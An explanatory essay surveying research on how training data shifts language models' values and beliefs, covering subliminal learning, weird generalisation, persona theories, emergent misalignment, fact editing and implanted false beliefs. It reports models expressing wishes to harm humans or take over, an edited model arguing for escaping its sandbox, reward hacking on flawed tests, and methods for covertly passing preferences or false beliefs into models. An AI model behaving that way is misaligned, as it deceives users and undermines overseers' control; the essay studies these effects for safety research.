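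When Liu and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, agreement stayed close to the first group's share of the data. The models still acquired the preference, and it still grew with that share, but they no longer exaggerated it. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, by contrast, reasoning made models more likely to follow the superficial feature. The results are compatible because Liu and colleagues trained their models on reasoning that argued for each group's answer, while Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models without such training to think before predicting.

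### Values learned from examples of helpfulness

The survey answers were explicit opinions, but in *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues studied ordinary post-training data, which is mainly meant to teach a model to follow instructions. They asked models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. They repeated this at many points during training to see when the models' stances changed.

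Most of the change came early in SFT, and its direction depended on the dataset. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability that Llama 3 3B would give a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. The model came close to its peak neutrality within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15 points.

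These stances match those in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, probably because their answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive. The models acquired these views on immigration along with the ability to follow instructions, although neither dataset was meant to teach them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stance, since the datasets also differ in subject, style and origin.

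Bhatia and colleagues report that later training on two popular preference datasets produced changes on abortion, immigration and climate change that were mostly below 15 points, but one method increased support on climate change by 27 points. Their description of the effect as minimal is therefore somewhat too strong.

The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took the same side and differed in length, tone or writing style. To test the effect of answers that took opposite sides, the researchers generated supportive and opposed answers to 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were labelled as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a related method that doesn't compare the model with the starting model, raised it by 15. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the starting model, had no effect.

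When the researchers labelled answers opposing immigration as better, DPO moved the model only partway toward that position, because the model was unlikely to oppose immigration after SFT. The formula for fully trained DPO also implies that the result depends on the starting point, since it multiplies the old odds.

Given these experiments, it seems less likely that ordinary preference data will accidentally teach a model a hostile view of the Harrow Dam. If both answers in most pairs take the same view of the dam, the pairs mainly teach style. The risk arises when the preferred answers are consistently more hostile than the rejected ones, for example because raters prefer polished answers and the polished answers happen to be the hostile ones.

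Even data chosen to teach one value can affect others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched existing preference datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly better reflected a particular value. They assembled 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values and trained a separate copy of each of four models on each set. They then tested every copy on 66 values, using situations in which two values recommended different actions. If a model acted on a value in a share a of the cases before training and a larger share a′ afterwards, its score for that value was

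(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

A rise from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, which means that training removed a quarter of the failures.

The researchers tried to predict these side effects before training. Similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted them (rank correlation 0.05). They got better predictions (0.45) by comparing the model's activations when it gave answers that reflected each value. A developer who reads only the names and definitions of values therefore can't tell much about what else a model will learn. The cause of the side effects is less clear. The data may have taught both values because the more honest answer in a pair was also the kinder one, or the model may represent honesty and kindness in overlapping ways.

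### Preferences in answers to unrelated questions

A model can also pass on a preference through data that never mention it. In their experiments with opinion mixtures, Liu and colleagues used some of the trained Llama models as teachers. For each pair of groups, they chose one teacher that sided with the first group and one with the second. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions about language, general knowledge or school arithmetic. They then trained smaller student models on the answers, a method called distillation that developers commonly use to make cheaper models.

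The gap is the difference in agreement between the two teachers' students. For example, if the pro-Democratic teacher's student has an agreement of 0.56 and the pro-Republican teacher's student has 0.48, the gap is 0.08. The gap was positive for every training method, pair of groups, student model and type of question. Two of the three student models came from different families than the teacher.

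The teachers' answers to general knowledge questions could reveal some of their opinions, since the questions cover the humanities and social sciences. The teachers could also have picked up a habit of choosing early or late options, which their students then applied to the survey questions. Neither explanation fits the arithmetic problems well, because these had written solutions instead of options. The students trained on these solutions must have learned from some other pattern in the teachers' answers.

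In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a more extreme case, called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, for example, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. After discarding any output that contained more than numbers, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student, which had never seen the instruction, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

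van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5 7B. It was smaller in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in the French company Mistral's Ministral 8B. It was stronger for politicians than for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher. The effect also occurred, more weakly, when the teachers wrote chess moves. But three animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from teachers that loved them.

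The teacher's preference for pandas was not obvious from its number sequences. A simple classifier trained to tell them from ordinary sequences scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The dispute over subliminal learning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on an economical method of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in a matrix of parameters W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

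W′ = W + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α controls the size of the change. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,000.

In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and weak at very low or very high ranks. Full fine-tuning produced no effect. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One Qwen student was trained, under a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about its favourite animal under the same prompt, but in less than 1% under a prompt that identified it as Qwen.

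Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Lower ranks need a higher learning rate, the setting that determines how much each training step changes the parameters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

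They think the effect depends on how tightly training limits changes to the model, not on LoRA itself. When they penalized large changes, high-rank students acquired the preference too, which further supports this explanation. More unique training examples also strengthened the effect, although full fine-tuning needed far more of them than low-rank training. They suggest that a tightly limited model has to find a simple change that fits all of the numbers, and that a preference for cats may be such a change.

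This fits the evidence better than the claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. But Feng and colleagues reported each result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, after excluding student models whose output had become incoherent. Their figures therefore show how large the effect can be under favourable settings, and it might be much smaller in an ordinary fine-tuning run. Both groups agree that full fine-tuning on a modest number of sequences from a prompted teacher doesn't pass on the preference.

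The implications for pretraining are less clear, since it changes all of a model's parameters but also uses an enormous amount of text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found the effect in Pythia-160M, a very small base model, so it doesn't require a model already trained as an assistant. The strength of the effect varied widely with how the researchers had fine-tuned the teacher. Training the student longer could strengthen the effect, but also made the student worse at predicting text.

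### What passes from teacher to student

Most of these experiments measure liking for an animal rather than moral judgment, and more complex opinions may be harder to transmit. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompting the teacher to hold a simple preference passed it on in only one of four models, and the same method failed to pass on the opinion that "AI is superior to humans". The political opinions in Liu and colleagues' distillation experiment are closer to moral judgments, but the teachers had learned them through training, which may make them easier to pass on than an instruction in a prompt.

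The student may also learn a preference close to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 related traits and measured the increase in the student's probability of naming each of the 30. A teacher that favoured emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56%, a trait from the same group of similar traits as the teacher's did. If moral attitudes transfer the same way, a teacher that disapproves of one dam might leave its student with a broader dislike of dams or construction projects.

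A student that trains only on numbers can't learn a claim about the world from them, but it could learn a bare association. Some researchers think that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, so learning those numbers makes "owl" more likely. Others, as Feng and colleagues describe, think the student reconstructs the internal effect of the teacher's instruction. That would resemble inferring a speaker, since the student becomes more like the character that produced the numbers. Either account would help explain why the effect is usually strongest when teacher and student start from the same model.

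Ordinary text can carry a preference from one model to another. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that admires, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to the country. A student from another model family can still acquire the preference. Later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and language models could often identify these traces by reading. This is closer to the hostile articles about the Harrow Dam than to a hidden code in numbers, because the attitude remains in the writing after the filters have removed apparent references to its subject.

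Developers can even pass on a preference without generating any new text. Logit-linear selection starts with an existing set of preferred and rejected answers and asks how an instruction such as "You love owls" would change a model's opinion of each pair. If r is the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, the score is

w = log r (with the instruction) − log r (without it)

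If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and three times as likely with it, w is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method keeps only the pairs with the highest scores, and a student trained on them by DPO can acquire the preference. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, this worked only when β was large enough to keep the student near its starting point. A developer who uses a model to filter preference data could do something similar by accident, because the model's own leanings may influence which pairs it selects.

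## Narrow facts that change a model's wider character

A model can also draw a broad lesson from examples that express no opinion and that anyone can understand, unlike the number sequences from a teacher model that prefers owls. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names, it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They call such effects weird generalisation.

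The hostile articles about the Harrow Dam contain words like "monstrous", which a model could learn to associate with the dam. A list of birds contains no such words, so if training on one changes a model's values, the change must come from what the examples suggest about the speaker, or from other things the model associates with them.

### Old bird names and Israeli dishes

The bird dataset had only 208 examples, and the model trained on them three times. Every prompt asked for a bird species, and every answer was a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. Afterwards, the model cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. When asked how many states the US has, it answered 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

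Place names had a similar effect. When the researchers trained a model to use the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia, it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. They also repeated some of their experiments on a range of open models, so these effects are not limited to GPT-4.1.

A model that mistakes the present for the 1880s could also adopt moral views from that period. Many writers of the time held opinions about empire and women's suffrage that most people now reject. A model that had taken on the period's outlook would share those opinions, but one that was wrong only about the date might describe the laws of the time and condemn them. Asking whether women should be able to vote, rather than whether they can, would help to tell these cases apart.

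In an experiment closer to value judgments, Betley and colleagues trained a model to name only Israeli food when asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Naming a dish doesn't express a political position, so the model did not copy these opinions from its training examples.

The researchers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable subject. After the training, features related to Israel in general were more active but those related to Israeli food were not, so the model had evidently learned something broader than food.

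This could be a simple association that makes Israel more prominent on any subject. It could also be an inference about the speaker, since someone who always suggests Israeli food is more likely than most people to be Israeli or to sympathise with Israel. Such an inference more easily explains why the model took Israel's side instead of just mentioning the country more often. However, Betley and colleagues note that a variety of different features seem to contribute to the effect, which makes a single coherent character less likely.

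Changing the users' prompts in the training data to ask for "an Israeli dish" could provide better evidence. Naming one would then reveal nothing about the speaker, but the text would mention Israel at least as often. The pro-Israel answers should therefore persist if they come from an association, and disappear if they come from the model's inference about the speaker.

### Why a broad change can fit narrow data

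It is puzzling that the bird model did not simply learn to use old names for birds. Betley and colleagues explain this by comparing three hypotheses about the assistant. It could be modern in every context, belong to the nineteenth century in every context, or belong to the nineteenth century only when someone asks about birds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis after training is proportional to

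P(examples | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, a modern assistant gives an outdated name 1% of the time, and an assistant with either of the other characters does so 50% of the time. The starting weights represent how plausible each hypothesis is before training.

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Chance of one outdated name | Weight after five examples | Final probability |
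|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern in every context | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.03% |
| Nineteenth-century in every context | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 90.9% |
| Nineteenth-century only about birds | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03125 | 9.1% |

Five examples are enough to make the modern assistant very improbable, even though it started out far more probable than the alternatives. But the broad and narrow hypotheses predict the examples equally well, so the broad one stays ten times as likely no matter how many bird examples the model trains on. Extra examples did not help models tell a value from a style in the *Deep Value Benchmark* for the same reason.

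The explanation therefore depends on why the model would favour the broad hypothesis to begin with. Betley and colleagues suggest that the narrow hypothesis is more complex in a way that fine-tuning penalises, even though it looks easy to learn because all the prompts ask for the same thing. They cite 2025 work by Turner and colleagues on models trained to give malicious medical advice. A model that was harmful only about medicine needed larger parameters than a generally harmful one to fit the training data equally well. Researchers could make the same measurement on the bird models.

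Pretraining may also favour the broad hypothesis. GPT-4.1's training data presumably includes many texts by nineteenth-century writers, but none by people who write as if they lived in the nineteenth century only when they discuss birds. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on few examples, so it probably had to rely on representations it already had. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that tight limits on how much a model can change make it more likely to pick up an unrelated preference.

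The weakness of this account is that nobody has measured the hypotheses' starting weights. If the model had learned only the bird names, the same account could explain that by saying the narrow hypothesis had started ahead. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it, and they doubt that a general predictive theory will be easy to find.

The account predicts that a model should learn a narrower lesson if its training data also includes modern answers to questions about other subjects. Suppose each such answer were 50 times as likely under the narrow hypothesis as under the broad one. Two of them would turn odds of 10 to 1 for the broad hypothesis into odds of 250 to 1 against it. Fine-tuning only loosely resembles Bayesian updating, so it would probably take more than two.

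### The persona explanation

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a more specific explanation. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

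One way to predict what a training example will teach is to ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who uses archaic bird names probably lived in the nineteenth century, and would also think that the US had 38 states.

Training a model on descriptions of the Assistant can also change the Assistant's character. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing this. If Brazilek and Tidmarsh's texts about empathetic AI systems work the same way, they may have made Llama more compassionate by changing its representation of an assistant's character.

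The persona explanation is largely compatible with the Bayesian one. It also explains where the starting weights come from, since characters familiar from pretraining start with more weight than unfamiliar ones. But Betley and colleagues use the word "persona" more loosely, to mean any set of behaviours and characters that share the assumption that it is the nineteenth century, not necessarily one coherent person.

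### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known result of this kind is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming.

According to the persona explanation, the model learns from the code what kind of assistant it is. A person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's program is unlikely to be competent and ethical, and may well be malicious. A malicious person would also behave badly in other situations. The training examples contain no moral statements, so the model's new attitudes come from what the code implies about its author's character.

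If the user in the training prompts explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code on request is evidence that the model follows instructions, not that it is malicious. Developers use this idea, called inoculation prompting, to limit other unwanted effects of training.

This is good evidence against a simple association between insecure code and evil, because that association should form whether or not the user asked for the code. But the difference may also arise because a request for insecure code already makes a model likely to produce it, so training may change the model's parameters less. Researchers could check this by comparing models whose parameters had changed by the same amount.

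In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active when the model was emergently misaligned. Steering the model along this feature after training could strengthen or weaken its bad behaviour. In pretraining text, the feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the fine-tuning drew on a kind of character the model had already learned.

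*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a different explanation, in which training on insecure code degrades the internal structures that earlier training had built to keep the model aligned. Such a model would behave badly because it had lost those safeguards, without having taken on a villain's character. This might explain why a model complies with harmful requests, but it doesn't explain the bird experiment, because removing safety training from a modern model would not make it think the telegraph was new.

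### What would test the persona explanation

The persona and complexity explanations both fit most existing results, so to distinguish them it would help to train a model on something no familiar character would do. For example, a model could learn to answer every question about birds with a seven-letter word. If it then used seven-letter words in answers about cooking and law, simplicity would be enough to explain a broad change. If it did so only for birds, a broad change might require a familiar character.

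Researchers could also make a new character familiar to a model before fine-tuning it on old bird names, by training it on many documents by present-day birdwatchers who prefer the old names but are otherwise modern. The persona explanation predicts that the fine-tuned model would act like one of these birdwatchers and still give the correct number of states. An explanation based only on the size of the parameter changes gives no obvious reason to expect this.

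Testing the bird model outside conversations would also be useful. If only the Assistant has changed, the model should still continue a newspaper article about the internet in a modern way. The result may be ambiguous, because an assistant's traits can appear in text it isn't supposed to have written. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin toss. Heads would lead to a task Claude liked, and tails to one it disliked. In one example, the model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's skew towards heads as possible "persona leakage", and say they are unsure how completely personas explain what AI assistants do.

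Some evidence comes from varying the character a model plays during training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a default persona influences a model's behaviour under every system prompt. What the model learns under one prompt should spread to other prompts if the first evokes a character close to this default, but should stay with that character if it is very different.

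They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to show one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and exploiting flaws in programming tests. They measured how narrowly each lesson spread as

narrowness = score under the training prompt − average score under other prompts

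A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% under others has a narrowness of 60 percentage points. The researchers measured how far a prompt was from the default by comparing the model's average activations on 10,000 web texts with and without that prompt. Lessons learned under prompts further from the default were narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

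Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then trained it to flatter users under that prompt. This reduced narrowness from 26.0 to 5.6. When they instead matched the playful prompt to one of three other characters, narrowness fell only to between 11.3 and 14.0. In another experiment, penalising changes to a reference persona during reinforcement learning cut the rate at which the model exploited flawed tests from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%.

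These results fit the persona explanation, but it may be possible to explain them without it. The measure of distance captures any difference in how the model processes text under two prompts, and we would expect a lesson to spread more between similar contexts even if no characters were involved. A habit of mentioning goblins also spread widely when the training prompt was close to the default, although it is not a trait of any familiar kind of person. The study also concerns spread between system prompts, while the bird names affected answers about other subjects.

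Not every broad change in a model has to come from a change in the Assistant's character. When Kumar and colleagues limited how far their models could drift from the assistant persona, the models kept the beliefs they had learned about chatbot users.

A demanding test of an explanation is whether people who know it can predict a side effect from the training data alone. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to do this for 64 datasets whose effects ranged from easy to hard to foresee. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing, and a frontier language model was right in 86%. Side effects are therefore far from random, but asking what sort of person would write a text is evidently harder before training than after it.

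### Ten edited facts and a shift in ethics

Developers can also change what a model knows without training it on new documents. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, alters a matrix of the model's parameters so that the model gives a chosen answer to a factual question. Like LoRA with a rank of 1, it adds a rank-one matrix to the existing one, but it targets a particular fact.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used ROME to make ten sequential edits to Llama 3 8B.

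| Subject of the edit | New answer |
|---|---|
| Year Thomas Farnaby died | 1815 |
| Father of Jane Seymour | Henry Seymour |
| Date Joan Standing died | 16 May 2008 |
| City where Abel Seyler lived when he died | Tirana |
| Year the Kh-58 missile entered service | 1980 |
| University connected with Gar Forman | Brown University |
| Mother of Bushra al-Assad | Reba al-Assad |
| Where Mohammad Naseem lived when he died | Tajikistan |
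| Year the SR N15X class entered service | 1990 |
| University connected with Rose Ann Scamardella | Columbia University |

Some of these answers are false (Farnaby, an English schoolmaster, died in 1647), but none concerns right and wrong. After the edits, the model appeared more willing to justify harm and deception, and more inclined to favour maximising utility and gaining dominance. For instance, the original model tended to discuss confining an AI to a sandbox as a safety measure, while the edited model tended to call it imprisonment and argued more often for escape.

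To find such differences, Pope and colleagues gave both models the same prompts. Some asked whether the model would make a particular statement, and these statements covered 135 categories of behaviour and belief. GPT-5 read 20 answers from each model in a category and described how the two sets differed. A second language model then received this description and new answers, without labels showing which model had written them, and scored how well each answer matched the description of the original model. It made 200 of these judgments for each description.

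The researchers summarised the scores as an AUC, the probability that the judge gives a higher score to a random answer from the original model than to a random answer from the edited one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. They accepted a description only if its AUC was significantly above 0.5 after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. On average, 41 of the 135 descriptions passed.

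This procedure doesn't always find differences. When the researchers compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions passed. The ethical differences it found after the edits were small. The description of the edited model as more willing to deceive and break promises for good ends had an AUC of 0.583, and the one about escaping a sandbox had an AUC of 0.584. In other categories, the sandbox description was no better than guessing. On a yes-or-no version of the same statements, the edited model's agreement changed by less than two percentage points in these categories.

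The judge also may not have been responding to ethics. Each description mentioned several differences, and the one about deception also said that the edited model used religious and psychological language. A judge could have recognised the edited model by that language alone. GPT-5 produced the general theme of ethical drift by summarising the descriptions that had passed, and the researchers did not test the theme separately. The number of accepted descriptions also depended on the judge. The average per set of prompts fell from about 29 to 14 when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the usual one.

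The evidence that the edits changed what the model wrote about is much stronger. The edited model often drifted into politics and human rights in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It described film and television actors as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination, and the description of this difference had an AUC of 0.877. Pope and colleagues connect the drift to edits such as the one naming Tirana, the capital of Albania. The link looks like a bare association. An edit about where a theatre director died seems to have brought in other things people write about the region, including stories of persecution that the edit did not contain.

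The ethical shift might simply be a result of damage from the edits, since a model that has become worse at following an argument might defend harm more often. The edited model also repeated itself, contradicted itself, inserted advertising and turned open questions into multiple-choice tests. The edits disturbed facts about similar subjects too. The model's average score for leaving those facts unchanged was 0.80, where 1 would mean no disturbance.

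The study used one model, one set of ten edits and one editing method, so it can't separate the effect of the new facts from the effect of changing the parameters. ROME also writes an answer directly into the parameters, whereas a model that reads about the Harrow Dam learns by predicting the text. A stronger experiment would compare these edits with ten true ones, ten about other regions, and random parameter changes of the same size. It would also teach the same ten answers by ordinary fine-tuning. If the random changes made the model equally willing to justify deception, the content of the facts would not be responsible.

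## Warnings and labels attached to claims in training text

Pope and colleagues edited facts in Llama 3 8B without any signal to the model that some of the new answers were false. Ordinary text often contains such signals. Fact-checkers repeat a rumour to deny it, and newspapers print hostile columns under the heading "Opinion". If models took account of these signals during training, developers could limit the effect of evaluative framing just by labelling it.

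### Claims marked as false

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that each described an invented claim and repeatedly warned that it was false. The models' average rate of belief in the claims still rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% after training on documents without warnings. Models also came to believe claims when the warnings were denser and when the text was labelled as fiction.

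The models could understand the warnings. When given the same documents in a prompt, they recognised that the claims were false. That prompt contained both the warning and the question, whereas a model trained on the documents is later given only the question.

Even in a prompt, models sometimes fail to discount a bad source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave a Gemma and a Qwen model a predictor's answers to multiple-choice questions, along with the predictor's stated accuracy. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when that accuracy was 0%, which should have moved them away from it.

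Mayne and colleagues found that a negation works better inside the claim than in a separate warning. The training loss may explain this. Suppose every document contains the sentences "The next statement is false. The Harrow Dam flooded forty farms." Training makes "flooded forty farms" more probable after "The Harrow Dam". The model can achieve this by learning that the dam flooded farms, or by learning that people write this after a warning. Both fit the documents equally well, and no document shows what to write about the dam without a warning.

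If the documents instead contain "The Harrow Dam did not flood any farms", the model has to predict the denial. A model that encoded the flood as true would give "did not" a low probability, so the loss directly penalizes that encoding. This is also evidence against the simplest associative explanation, since a model that stored only co-occurrence, as word vectors do, would learn much the same from both versions.

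*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on falsehoods that are explicitly labeled as false and paired with corrections. If this explanation is right, any benefit would come mostly from the corrections.

### How deeply a model believes

A model can agree with a claim without holding it firmly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three signs of a deep belief: it affects the model's answers on related subjects, it survives scrutiny, and the model's internal states represent it much like genuine knowledge. They taught Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts for each. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to "egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

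One model learned that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether it used this claim when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test whether models would abandon false beliefs under scrutiny, they asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also trained a classifier to separate true from false statements on other subjects, then applied it to the new claim.

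Most beliefs taught through documents did well on these tests, but the egregiously false ones were fragile. Putting a false fact in the prompt also affected related answers, but models often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the parameters directly, with a newer method similar to ROME, worked poorly.

Even the successfully implanted beliefs were not always like ordinary knowledge. A classifier trained to detect implanted falsehoods in a smaller model found most of them, missing only some of the most plausible ones. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when checking a text.

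Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened models' belief only in the egregious facts. For the other facts, neither a longer notice that identified the false parts nor one that attributed the document to "Makebelievistan" worked any better. Yet models easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. A warning may therefore matter mainly when a model already has strong reasons to doubt the claim.

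### Pretending and believing

One instruction did prevent a model from believing the false facts. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt listed these facts and told it to pretend they were true. When they later removed the prompt, the model did not believe the facts. They suggest that it had learned to play a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document.

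Training a model to assert something it doesn't believe may have a downside. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 recent events using two datasets. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the false version in its answers and never admit that it was false. For the second, the instruction described a coherent world in which the false version was true. They removed the instructions before training on the answers.

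The coherent story produced deeper belief and, for 11 of the 12 events, less misaligned behaviour on unrelated questions. Within each dataset, models that still represented the true version more strongly tended to be more misaligned. Harmful content does not explain the difference, since a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset. However, the datasets differed in wording, and the researchers did not directly vary the strength of belief.

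Removing the instruction from the training data may be why these models became misaligned, much as training on insecure code makes a model misaligned when the user has not asked for insecure code. Keeping the instruction in the data would test this.

### What belief tests can miss

A model can pass tests of belief depth and still not behave as the belief would suggest. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix those flaws. These documents are closer to evaluative framing than documents that give a false baking temperature. The model approved of reward hacking on direct questions and in related tasks, and kept this view when challenged.

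The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting faulty programming tests. It became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Learning these exploits should not have made the model worse in other ways if it had learned to treat them as harmless. Putting a message similar to the documents' in the prompts during this training did prevent the wider misalignment.

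Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. In another experiment, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical stances did lead models to adopt those stances after learning to hack. Giving a model a new association may therefore be easier than overriding an old one.

Direct questions can also exaggerate how much a false belief affects decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. They then played a game in which their answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of cities determined which of eight cards was chosen as the capital. Training on the false statements increased choices of the false capital by only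 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game automatically corrects some wrong answers, which reduces the effect, but the result shows that a measured belief doesn't translate directly into decisions.

### Warnings about behaviour

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether warnings stop a model from copying what they warn against. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on insecure code that was either presented as correct or marked with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". On new programming requests, the model wrote insecure code 16.7% of the time before fine-tuning, 83.3% after training on the code presented as correct, and 76.7% after training on the code with warnings.

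The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% was not statistically significant, but the warnings may still have had an effect. The reported rates are all multiples of one thirtieth. If each came from 30 outputs, the warnings could have reduced insecure code by more than 20 percentage points, or even increased it somewhat.

Every output from the model trained on marked code also contained the warning format. The model had learned to write the warning next to insecure code rather than to avoid writing such code. Training on prose descriptions of the vulnerabilities, without code, raised the rate only to 33.3%, so leaving out insecure code seems to work better than labelling it.

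### Judgments marked as opinions

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a model ignores a note that a moral judgment is only the author's opinion. The results for false claims make it plausible that it would, but an opinion note, unlike a warning, doesn't imply that what follows is wrong.

The position of a label may matter, as it does for negation. If a heading labels a hostile article as opinion, the model still trains on the unqualified sentence "The Harrow Dam is monstrous". In "Campaigners called the Harrow Dam monstrous", the attribution is part of the sentence itself. This might teach the model that campaigners condemn the dam instead of teaching it to condemn the dam, though "monstrous" still appears next to the dam's name.

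In the closest experiment, which concerns beliefs about oneself, Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions to everyday events in four ways, then measured how far the belief behind them spread to other kinds of question. The table shows the average percentage-point increase in how often each model chose the reply that matched the belief.

| Presentation of the reactions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
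|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought…") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the reactions to Sam reduced the spread by only about a fifth to a quarter. The attribution may not be the cause, because the thought record, which was in the first person, reduced the spread more. Models trained on Sam's thoughts also changed their judgments of themselves almost as much as their judgments of Sam. If moral attitudes behave similarly, attributing hostility to a named campaigner would weaken its effect on the model without removing it.

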